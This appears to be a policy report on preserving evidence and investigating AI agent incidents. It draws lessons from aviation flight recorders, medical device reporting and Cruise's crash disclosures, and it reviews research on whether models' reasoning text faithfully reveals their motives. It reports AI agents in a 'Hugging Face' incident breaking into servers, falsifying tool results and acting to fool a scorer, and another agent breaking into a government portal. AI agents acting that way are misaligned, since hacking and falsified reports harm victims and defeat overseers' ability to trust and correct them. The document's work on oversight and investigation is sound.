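### Reasoning text as evidence of cause

Investigators can read an agent's reasoning text before running any experiments, and research from 2025 gives some idea of when to rely on it.

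In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint to the answer hidden in the prompt. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In most cases, then, the reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer.

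These hints were easy to use without written working. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR used harder hints, which the models had to work through step by step, and the reasoning text then nearly always showed that the model had used them. Both studies tested models that are now old, so the exact rates may no longer hold. The difference between easy and hard hints still makes sense, because a model can make a simple choice without writing about it but would find it difficult to carry out a long plan without notes.

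How useful an agent's written reasoning is to a regulator therefore depends on the kind of incident. If an agent spends hours breaking into a company's servers, its reasoning probably contains much of the plan. But a hiring agent that rejects an applicant in one step may give an acceptable reason and omit the one that decided the outcome. Investigators would learn more by changing the applicant's name or age and running the agent again than by reading its reasoning.

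In the Hugging Face transcripts, the agents planned openly in their reasoning. Some falsified tool calls, but they showed no sign of trying to falsify the reasoning itself. The investigators are not sure why. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning text, so the agents had little reason to expect anyone to score it. If a developer penalised models for incriminating reasoning, the models might learn to leave it out. An incident report that relies on reasoning text should therefore state whether the developer trained the model on that text.

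Investigators can also test an explanation they find in the text. In this case, an investigator with access to the model could recreate the situation and credibly tell half the groups that no scorer would read their transcripts. If those groups attacked much less often than the rest, that would support the agents' stated motive of fooling the scorer.

An agent's later explanation of why it acted is much weaker evidence, because the model has no separate memory of the run. It reads the transcript and writes a new explanation, much as an outsider would.

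### What to freeze on the first day

Most of these methods fail if one ingredient is missing, and several ingredients can disappear within days. Article 73 of the AI Act requires notice before some changes to a system but no copy of the old version, so a company has to make this list its own routine. On the day it discovers a possible serious incident, it should preserve the following, starting with what disappears soonest:

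1. **The run itself.** Save the full text the model received at each step, the raw reasoning, tool calls and results, along with the seeds and sampling settings. Suspend automatic deletion, and ask the model provider to do the same with its copies.
2. **The environment.** Copy the agent's memory, its files, the document stores it searched and the web pages it read. If the agent is still running, take a snapshot of its machine before shutting it down, unless the delay would allow more harm.
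3. **The software around the model.** Save the system prompt, tool definitions, harness, permissions, and any filters or monitors that were active.
4. **The serving records.** Save the logs that show which model version answered each request, on what type of hardware, with which software and number format.
5. **The model.** Keep the exact weights, along with software that can still run them.
6. **The training records.** Put a hold on the training data and the records of how the developer used them. These are large but change slowly, so copying can usually wait.

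The company should then hash the copies and deposit the hashes with an outside party.

The deployer can do most of the first three, but the rest usually requires the provider. The deployer's contract should therefore require the provider to preserve this material on request and confirm that it has. Otherwise, the provider may retire the model on schedule without knowing that anyone needs it.

A provider can keep a dangerous model's weights without keeping the model in use, as OpenAI did with its encrypted copy of the main model in the Hugging Face case. Storage is cheap compared with training. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight. Running the model again years later could be harder, because the old software may not work on new chips. The provider should therefore test whether the saved copy runs, using an isolated system, while the original machines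 are still available.

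## Aviation: protected recorders and independent investigators

After an incident, a company that runs an AI agent must quickly decide what to save. An airline has fewer such decisions to make, because regulators specified years earlier what its aircraft's recorders must contain, and an outside body takes possession of the recorders after a crash. This system has influenced people who work on AI incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, because aviation and nuclear power already collected their failures systematically.

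### Flight recorders

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading and the positions of the controls. US rules list 88 parameters for airliners built since August 2002, with a range, accuracy and sampling rate for each. The recorder must hold at least the last 25 hours of data. The cockpit voice recorder stores what the pilots say to each other and over the radio, along with background noise. Investigators can use clicks and engine sounds to work out engine speed or when the landing gear moved, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

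A flight recorder's memory is held in an armoured case and, under the current industry standard, must survive a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Airlines must also check recorders that have never been in an accident. Under international standards, they normally read out a recording every year to confirm that the data are usable. The AI Act's logging articles require no such test, so a company may discover that its logs are incomplete only when an investigator asks for them.

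Early voice recorders, from 1966, kept 30 minutes of sound, and the US minimum later rose to two hours. A recorder runs for as long as the aircraft has power, and once its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest audio. A crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the recording. When an aircraft lands safely after a frightening event, the audio of that event can be overwritten unless someone remembers to switch the recorder off.

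Regulation (EU) 996/2010 therefore requires everyone involved to preserve documents, material and recordings, and specifically to prevent the erasure of cockpit conversations after the flight. Until investigators arrive, nobody may disturb the wreckage except for safety or to help the injured. A separate rule makes airlines keep the original recordings for 60 days unless the investigators direct otherwise. Article 73 of the AI Act is much weaker, since it only requires a provider to notify the authority before making certain changes.

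### Who runs the investigation

The international rules for accident investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, may each send a representative. They can bring advisers, who often work for the manufacturer or the airline.

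This lets the companies' experts examine the wreckage, attend the recorder readouts and suggest lines of inquiry. The participating countries also receive a draft report, usually with 60 days to comment. But the investigating authority decides which comments to accept, and a country that still disagrees can only ask it to append the rejected comments to the final report.

Regulation 996/2010 requires every EU country to have a permanent investigation authority that is independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with its task. The regulator approved the aircraft and inspected the companies, so its own mistakes may have contributed to an accident. Investigators take control of the recorders and have a right to relevant information from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator, without needing anyone's consent.

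Investigators should publish a final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. They can recommend changes but not order them, although recipients have 90 days to explain what they are doing in response.

In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separate from the FAA. It invites manufacturers and airlines to join an investigation as "parties", whose employees help gather facts. The NTSB analyzes the facts and determines the probable cause, and parties may not release information from the investigation without its approval.

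### Reports from pilots and engineers

Most aviation safety events never get this kind of investigation. Regulation (EU) 376/2014 covers a long list of lesser events, including near misses, and the first report usually comes from an individual.

| | Occurrence reporting | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | Regulation 376/2014 | Regulation 996/2010 |
| Events | Listed safety events, including near misses | Accidents and serious incidents |
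| Who writes the account | Pilots, engineers, controllers and others, then their employer | An independent authority |
| First deadline | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the employer | Notification without delay |
| Follow-up | Where there is a safety risk, first analysis within 30 days and final analysis in principle within three months | Final report within 12 months if possible |
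| Evidence | A short report with standard fields | Recorders, wreckage, interviews and company records |

National databases must not contain the reporter's name or other personal details. Employers must not punish anyone on the basis of a report, and authorities must generally not bring legal proceedings over an unintended breach they learned of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

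A single report of this kind is weak evidence of what happened, because it may contain little more than one person's account. The reports are valuable because there are so many of them. The EU's central database holds well over a million, and the voluntary US scheme run by NASA receives roughly 100,000 in a normal year. The NTSB, by contrast, investigates somewhat more than a thousand civil aviation accidents a year, most of them involving small private aircraft.

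The AI Act puts its reporting duty on companies, so individual engineers have no deadline for reporting something odd they notice. Under an aviation-style rule, the OpenAI staff who found the agents' message board on 27 June would have had to report it within three days, well before the attack on Hugging Face. The report might not have prevented anything, since the company's leaders failed to see what the discovery meant, but it would have given a dated record to someone whose job was to look for patterns.

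### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. The airline's manual required pilots to cut the voice recorder's power if they could, but they left it running. By the time maintenance staff cut the power, the earliest surviving audio dated from about 80 minutes after the blowout, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

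The captain and a flight attendant repeatedly tried and failed to speak over the interphone. Because the audio was lost, the NTSB could not tell whether anything besides the noise had prevented them from communicating.

Other evidence was enough to establish why the panel came off. The flight data recorder had kept about 68 hours of data, and searchers found the panel on the ground. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards. If they had been in place, the panel would have damaged the edges of the bolt holes as it moved, and the NTSB's laboratory found no such damage. Investigators also removed the bolts from the matching panel on the other side of the aircraft. That panel did not move until two people pulled it upwards with an estimated force of more than 150 pounds, which helps to explain how an unbolted panel could have stayed in place during earlier flights.

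Another, more important record was missing because nobody had written it. Boeing's procedures required a removal record whenever workers opened such a panel, and that record would have triggered an inspection after they closed it. Boeing had the right paperwork for 62 other openings or removals since 2018, but none for this one. Investigators pieced together the events from staff badge records, an internal tracking system, interviews and text messages. One message, which Boeing employees exchanged in September 2023 while discussing the cabin refit, included a photograph of the closed panel that showed three of the four bolt positions, all empty.

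The NTSB never identified who had opened or closed the panel. At a press briefing in June 2024, a Boeing executive said that the company knew which crew had closed it. The NTSB had not approved the briefing and responded by cutting off Boeing's access to the information the agency was still producing. At a hearing that August, the executive agreed that the interviews had not established who closed the panel. In the Hugging Face inquiry, by contrast, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report.

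In its finding of cause, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and it also listed the FAA's ineffective enforcement and audits as a contributing factor. If the FAA, as the regulator, had run the investigation, it would have had to reach that conclusion about its own work.

### Longer recordings

The Alaska case was one of 22 investigations since October 2018 that the NTSB lists as harmed by overwritten audio. Ten of them were runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. These are often near misses, after which the aircraft flies on and the recorder overwrites the audio of the incident. Evidence of an AI agent's error is lost in the same way if nobody notices the error, the agent keeps working, and its log has a fixed size or a short retention period.

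The NTSB asked for 25-hour voice recorders in 2018, after an Air Canada crew nearly landed on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco and the recording was lost. ICAO and the EU have required them since January 2021 on new aircraft above 27 tonnes, though ICAO's standard covers only commercial transport. The FAA proposed a rule in December 2023, a month before the Alaska accident. Congress went further in May 2024, requiring the longer recorders on new airliners from May 2025 and giving operators six years to fit them to existing ones.

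The FAA's February 2026 final rule covers only new aircraft. It sets deadlines of February 2027 and February 2029 for several aircraft types that Congress had left out. The FAA (2026) issued a notice in August reminding operators of the first deadline. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. Although the device was cheap and proven, the US took more than seven years to turn the recommendation into a rule.

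More storage doesn't remove the need to stop the recorder. The NTSB had asked for better shutdown procedures in 2002, and the FAA responded with advice. After the accident, Alaska Airlines made dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as pilots, responsible for preserving the audio, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA require similar procedures of all operators.

### Jeju Air flight 2216

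On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed without its landing gear at Muan, South Korea, and hit a concrete structure that held navigation antennas. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. The cockpit voice recorder and flight data recorder had both stopped at 8:59, about four minutes before the impact, according to Yeni Şafak's *Black boxes of South Korean plane stopped recording before crash*. The aircraft's automatic position broadcasts stopped at the same time, which AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* treats as evidence that the aircraft lost electrical power.

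A backup battery would have kept the missing voices and sounds, though not necessarily the flight data. The US has required a ten-minute backup supply for the voice recorder on airliners built since April 2010, but this aircraft dated from 2009. Similarly, if an AI agent's logger runs on the same machine as the agent, one crash may stop both.

Investigators turned to the debris, air traffic control records and video of the crash, and found traces of bird strikes in the engines. In 2025 South Korea's investigation board planned to announce that birds had hit both engines and that the pilots had then shut down the less damaged one. As of August 2026, it had not announced a formal cause, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026).

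The board belonged to the transport ministry, which added to the difficulty caused by the missing data. Critics also blamed the crash on the concrete structure, which experts said should have been breakable, and police later accused seven ministry officials of helping to produce false statements that it met regulations. Asia News Network's *One year after Jeju Air disaster, families still wait for answers* reports that the board called off an announcement in December 2025 after relatives objected that they could not question the findings or see the draft. Some suspected the board of protecting the ministry. The suspicion may be unfounded, but it was hard to answer because the board was part of the ministry.

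The board also handled some of the physical evidence badly. The Miami Herald reported that a government inquiry found wreckage mixed with human remains in bags in the open air and referred 12 officials for discipline, six of them from the board. By July 2026 the board had moved to the Prime Minister's office (정, 2026, *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*). The move was the main institutional reform after the crash, and Annex 13 had long called for that kind of independence.

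### How well the comparison fits AI agents

Flight recorders are useful partly because airspeed means the same thing on every airliner. Agents have different tools, and a call named "update record" might correct a spelling mistake at one company and move money at another. The AI Act leaves most providers to decide what to log. Still, nearly every agent has model inputs, tool calls, results and software versions. A regulator could probably remove most of this difference from aviation by standardising those fields and requiring companies to save their tool definitions.

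Even when a recorder is sealed, pilots can cut its power, and many aircraft have a button that erases the voice recording on the ground. Much of the protection for the evidence comes from investigators taking the recorder away. Outside checkpoints and independent records can protect evidence about AI agents in a similar way, and can start before anything goes wrong. Pilots cannot rewrite the altitude in the flight data recorder, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own tool results. An agent's recorder must therefore be protected from tampering by the agent as well as the company.

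The biggest disadvantage for AI investigators is the lack of wreckage. The undamaged bolt holes were evidence that nobody at Boeing had to decide to create or keep. In South Korea, searchers recovered another 62.1 kg of wreckage from the Jeju Air crash site almost two years after the accident (이, 2026, *제주항공 참사 로컬라이저 둔덕 재수색 완료...기체 잔해 62.1㎏ 수습*). An AI agent leaves traces in other companies' systems, but those are also records, and they are deleted on a schedule that someone has set.

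Investigators can't repeat an accident flight with the same pilots. The NTSB had to use the opposite door panel as a stand-in for the one that failed. If an AI provider has kept an exact copy of the model, investigators have something much better than a stand-in, and they can run it thousands of times.

Because models are easy to copy, a provider can replace every running copy in an afternoon, which makes deletion of evidence a bigger danger than it is after an aircraft crash. An aviation-style duty to leave the scene undisturbed would be unsafe if it kept a dangerous agent running, so an AI rule would have to require the provider to preserve a copy instead.

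Airliner crashes are rare enough for each to get a long investigation, while one fault in a popular agent could cause thousands of small incidents in a day. Aviation agencies handle large numbers of events by collecting short reports on many and investigating few in depth. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend a similar division for AI, with mandatory reports at first only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. That would keep the workload manageable, but near misses, from which aviation investigators learn a great deal, would be reported only voluntarily.

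Trade secrecy is a weaker objection than it first appears. The NTSB published detailed accounts of Boeing's work instructions, staffing and internal messages, even though Boeing has trade secrets too. But aircraft makers were already used to showing their designs to a regulator, while Gailmard and colleagues write that AI regulators have little in-house expertise and poor visibility into companies' systems, partly because companies invoke trade secrecy. A leaked model is also a more serious loss than a leaked drawing, since anyone with the weights can run the product. Investigators might therefore have to do some of their work on the developer's premises, which makes clear legal powers of access more important.

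### An investigation board for AI

The August inquiry into the Hugging Face attack took place on terms OpenAI had agreed to. A public board modelled on the NTSB could choose its own questions and dates, demand transcripts and interview staff without an invitation. It could also examine whether regulators had missed warnings. The EU's AI Office can already order companies to keep and hand over evidence, but it supervises those companies, so its own oversight could be in question, as the FAA's was in the Alaska case.

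A permanent board would also build up experience. The investigators at OpenAI had to invent a way to measure how many transcripts were missing. A board could reuse its methods, train staff before the next incident and publish findings that can be compared across companies.

Money and skills are obstacles. Gailmard and colleagues contrast the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with the $4 billion that Amazon alone had invested in Anthropic. A board would have to compete for people who can read model internals and search training data. Even with those people, it might find no clear cause. A bolt is either missing or not, but an agent's harmful action may depend on its training, its prompt and chance all at once.

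The NTSB published its Alaska report almost 18 months after the accident. An AI company would probably have replaced the model involved by then, so a board would need to issue early findings and urgent recommendations, as aviation authorities already do, and publish the full explanation later.

Countries have not settled which of them should lead the investigation of a cross-border AI incident. In aviation, Annex 13 normally gives the lead to the country where the aircraft crashed. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, the harm was in Australia and most of the evidence was presumably in the US. Countries have treaty duties to share evidence in such cases in aviation, but no equivalent treaty exists for AI.

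In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a similar body for software, the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the NTSB. It had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. It still published a severe report in 2024 on how hackers had read US officials' emails through Microsoft's cloud service. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were reviewing another attack. The 2024 report suggests that such a board can do useful work on software, and the dismissals are a good reason to establish the next one by statute.

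Companies may still resist keeping candid records that a board could find. McGregor argues that the companies that know most about a harm are discouraged from writing a detailed account because an opposing lawyer would want it. US law eases this problem in aviation by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits, although claimants can use the underlying facts. An AI board would probably need a similar rule, and safe harbours could give developers further protection. McGregor wants governments to begin with security incidents, where sharing information is less contentious, and sees H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, as a possible path to wider federal reporting.

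A board with legal powers seems worth having for a few severe cases each year, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face that existing laws may not cover. But recording duties should come first, because they cost less and every later investigation depends on them. The NTSB had all the authority it needed in Portland and still could not recover the audio. An AI board would have the same problem if it arrived after records had been deleted on a 30-day schedule.

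## Medical devices and automated vehicles: reports written by the manufacturer

Aviation investigators can take an aircraft's recorders from the airline, but after an incident with a medical device or an automated vehicle, the manufacturer usually keeps the data, investigates the cause and writes the report. Companies that run AI agents are in much the same position, so these two industries are a good test of how much a regulator can learn from standard forms.

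### EU rules for medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The regulation therefore covers near misses, which Article 73 of the AI Act leaves out. Manufacturers must also report recalls and similar safety measures, normally before carrying them out.

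The two laws have almost the same deadlines. The European Union has amended the device regulation since 2017, most recently in July 2026, but the table uses the text as first adopted.

| | Device regulation, Articles 87–89 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit | 15 days | 15 days |
| 10-day limit | Death, or an unexpected serious deterioration in health | Death |
| Two-day limit | Serious public health threat | Critical infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement |
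| Incomplete first report | Allowed | Allowed |
| Doubt about whether to report | The manufacturer must report | No rule |
| Less serious events | Report a significant rise in their number or severity | No rule |
| Role of the authority | Must monitor the manufacturer's investigation, and may intervene or start its own | Must take appropriate measures within seven days |

The rule on doubtful cases stops a manufacturer from waiting to report until it has settled the question in its own favour. Under Article 87, doctors and patients can also report a suspected serious incident directly to the authority, which then makes sure the manufacturer knows about it. If the manufacturer considers the incident not serious, it has to explain why, and the authority can overrule it and require a full report.

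Article 88 covers trends in lesser incidents and side effects. Before selling a device, the manufacturer sets out how often it expects them and how it will decide whether an increase is statistically significant. It must report an increase that could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. A similar rule for AI agents could catch a slow rise in small errors that never meet the threshold for a serious incident, although it would still rely on the company's own counts.

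Article 89 requires the manufacturer to investigate and to send a final report with its conclusions, but sets no deadline for that report. During the investigation, the manufacturer may not alter the device, or a sample from the same batch, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. Article 73 of the AI Act has nearly the same wording. The rule makes sense for a broken hip implant, because taking it apart may destroy the only evidence, but a software company can copy the faulty version before changing it.

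### Device identifiers and coded terms

Manufacturers in the EU use a standard Manufacturer Incident Report form, which identifies the product by its unique device identifier (UDI). One part of the UDI identifies the device model, and the other identifies the particular unit or batch, for example by serial number.

For software, the version replaces the batch. A bug fix needs only a new version number in the second part. If a change affects the software's performance, its safety or how it interprets data, the manufacturer needs a new identifier for the model, and a new algorithm can count as such a change. An authority can therefore tell whether two reports concern the same software if the manufacturer classified its updates correctly.

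The form also uses coded terms from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The codes come in seven lists. Suppose a program that checks brain scans for strokes misses one, and the patient receives treatment too late:

| List | Subject | Possible entry in this case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Problem with the device | Incorrect result |
| B | Type of investigation | Test of the device involved |
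| C | Findings | Software problem |
| D | Conclusion about the cause | Fault in the design |
| E | Patient's signs and symptoms | Stroke |
| F | Effect on the patient's health | Delayed treatment |
| G | Part of the device | Software |

With these codes, an official in Spain can find similar reports from Germany without reading German. The codes also make it practical for the Commission and national authorities to monitor the combined data for new risks, as Article 90 requires.

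But the manufacturer selects the codes for what went wrong and why, which are in lists C and D. In the stroke case, the program may have missed the stroke because its training data contained few scans from that type of scanner, because the hospital had changed its scanner settings, or because the model made one of the errors its maker expected. An official who sees only "software problem" can't tell which of these happened, and each would need a different remedy.

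### How Article 73 limits double reporting

An AI system in a medical device could fall under both laws. Article 73(10) of the AI Act requires providers of such systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Article 73(9) sets the same limit for providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

Suppose a hospital uses AI software, approved as a medical device, to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. If it ranks one patient too low and that patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under device law only. If it consistently ranks patients from one ethnic group too low, the manufacturer may also have to report a breach of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The same logs would then support two reports, possibly to different authorities. The Commission's draft AI form has a field for reports made under other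 laws, which should help officials connect the two.

This division spares companies duplicate work, but it means they will report most physical harm from medical AI to European regulators on a form designed for devices. The overlap may explain why the draft AI form has fields for batch and serial numbers but none for a system prompt.

### US device reports and the MAUDE database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its reporting rules for medical devices in 21 CFR Part 803. Gailmard and colleagues describe the scheme as combining mandatory reports from manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals with voluntary reports from health workers, patients and consumers.

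A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. If the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, it has five working days. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

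Part 803 also requires the manufacturer to report what it can reasonably find out, including by contacting the hospital or testing the device, and to send a supplement when it learns more. Submitting a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

The FDA publishes most of these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency warns users that the reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, late or unverified. Nobody can use MAUDE alone to calculate how often a device fails, because the database doesn't show how many devices are in use and many failures go unreported.

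### Late, misfiled and missing reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

| Time from the manufacturer's notice to its report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
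| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 15.5% |

Three manufacturers sent more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could considerably reduce late reporting by pursuing a few companies. The missing dates are harder to excuse, because a date is one of the simplest fields to fill in, and without it nobody can check whether the manufacturer met its deadline.

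Manufacturers also file reports in the wrong category. Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues (2021) searched the text of MAUDE reports for misclassified deaths and estimated that manufacturers had filed 23% of the reports describing a patient's death under another category, such as injury or malfunction.

For years the FDA also allowed some manufacturers to send summaries that it did not publish in MAUDE. Jewett (2019), in Kaiser Health News, found that MAUDE had 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the unpublished summaries covered nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the data. Article 87 of the EU regulation also allows summaries of similar, well-understood incidents. This is a reasonable way to save work if the totals are published where people look for incident reports.

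### Reports on AI-enabled devices

Reports about AI-enabled medical devices do not always contain enough information for an expert reader to tell whether the AI was involved. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to decide.

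Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a more definite result with 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, though they asked a broader question about where in the process things had gone wrong. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor scan, contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in how people used the device accounted for only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device. Agents can also fail because of bad input, as when a sound model acts on a misleading web page, so a form that covers only the model would leave out much of the cause.

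The newest of these studies, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* by Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), linked 823 AI-enabled devices to only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Many failures of the other 800 or so devices probably went unreported because nobody recognised them as reportable events. A program's failure to detect a tumour is harder to notice than a broken pump, because the doctor may miss the tumour too.

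Babic and colleagues also argue that the reporting categories suit broken machines better than AI. A model can become less accurate because its patients have changed since training, even if its code stays the same. This decline may never be reported because no single event marks its start. To detect it, someone has to compare the model's outputs with patients' later diagnoses.

These studies describe US reports, mostly about AI that is older and simpler than today's agents. Detailed logs from a hospital agent could give an investigator much more information, but the regulator would receive it only if the form required it or the manufacturer chose to include it.

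### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021. Its Standing General Order applies to the companies it names, currently 106. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

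A crash is reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it or during it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines, which run from the day the company receives notice:

| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Five days | Five days |
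| Vehicle towed away | Five days | No report for this reason alone |
| Property damage only | 15th of the next month, if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or the vehicle hit something or crashed alone | No report |

A company receives notice when it hears an allegation from any source, including a news story, even if it has not confirmed the allegation. This avoids a weakness of Article 73, under which the reporting deadline may depend on the provider's own view of whether its system caused the harm.

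The form includes the vehicle's make, model and identification number, the road conditions, the severity of any injuries and whether the driving system was on. It also has fields for the kinds of data available, such as video, and for a written narrative of events before, during and after the crash. The company does not have to attach the recordings. It can request confidentiality from NHTSA for only three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These are among the fields an outside researcher would most want to read.

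Companies that fail to report fully and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month but warns against using them to rank companies. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive, so a high count may only reflect a large fleet. Manufacturers of Level 2 cars may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. A company whose cars send back detailed data will learn of more crashes and therefore report more.

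The same could happen with AI agents. A company that logs everything and searches its logs would report more incidents than a careless competitor, and could look more dangerous as a result. Regulators could reduce this problem by also collecting the number of agent runs and a description of how each company looks for incidents.

### The 2025 amendment and the position in 2026

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and made reporting less demanding. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and they send an update only when they learn something materially new, rather than routinely on the tenth day. NHTSA also added the $1,000 threshold, stopped most duplicate reports and dropped Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away. Consumer Reports criticised that last change and argued that the government should strengthen the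 programme to get better data.

The order remains in force in this form until April 2028. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA decided to keep it unchanged for now and said it was planning a regulation to make the scheme permanent. The agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking roughly two hours.

Some commenters on the plan wanted the reports to be independently verified. NHTSA declined, saying that requirements such as "cryptographic audit ledgers" were outside the scope of an incident reporting scheme. It argued that verification would delay the reports and add to companies' work. It also said that it already compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, and can open an investigation. It refused to require reports of near misses for similar reasons.

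The argument about delay is persuasive for a five-day notice, which is meant to tell the agency where to look. It is weaker for evidence that a company could secure in advance. For example, a vehicle could automatically deposit a hash of its crash recording with an outside party without delaying the report. AI regulators also mostly lack the check that police reports provide, because police do not attend incidents such as an AI agent deleting a database.

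### What Cruise left out in October 2023

Cruise was a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

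According to the account Cruise published in January 2024, engineers at the consulting firm Exponent found that the car correctly tracked the pedestrian before the crash but then misclassified the collision as a side impact. As a result, it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

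Cruise's first press statement left out the dragging because its staff did not yet know about it, but they knew by the next morning. A 45-second video with nine camera views showed the whole sequence, and more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company met officials that day.

Cruise's staff planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials, including those from NHTSA, from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review the events, found that employees "remained silent" when the video froze, according to Gizmodo. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* confirms that the part showing the dragging did not play.

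Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day. Its written reports differed from the video, as this comparison shows. The NHTSA entries come from NHTSA's *Consent Order*, and the others from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | What Cruise supplied | Did it include the dragging? |
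|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Video to NHTSA | Yes |
| 3 October | One-day report to NHTSA | No |
| 3 October | Phone call to the state utilities commission | No |
| 11 October | Ten-day report to NHTSA | No |
| 19 October | Full video to the utilities commission | Yes |
| 3 November | Updated report to NHTSA | Yes |

The omission emerged because officials shared information. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency, and it then asked Cruise for the longer video. On 11 October, the DMV told the utilities commission's staff that this video existed. The commission had requested video on 5 October but did not receive the full recording until 19 October.

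On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The same day, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. The utilities commission called this misleading because Cruise had withheld the full account from the commission for 15 days.

The penalties came the following year:

- The utilities commission imposed $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024).
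- In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also had to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations, which the general order does not require. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.
- In November, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. It accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the terms.

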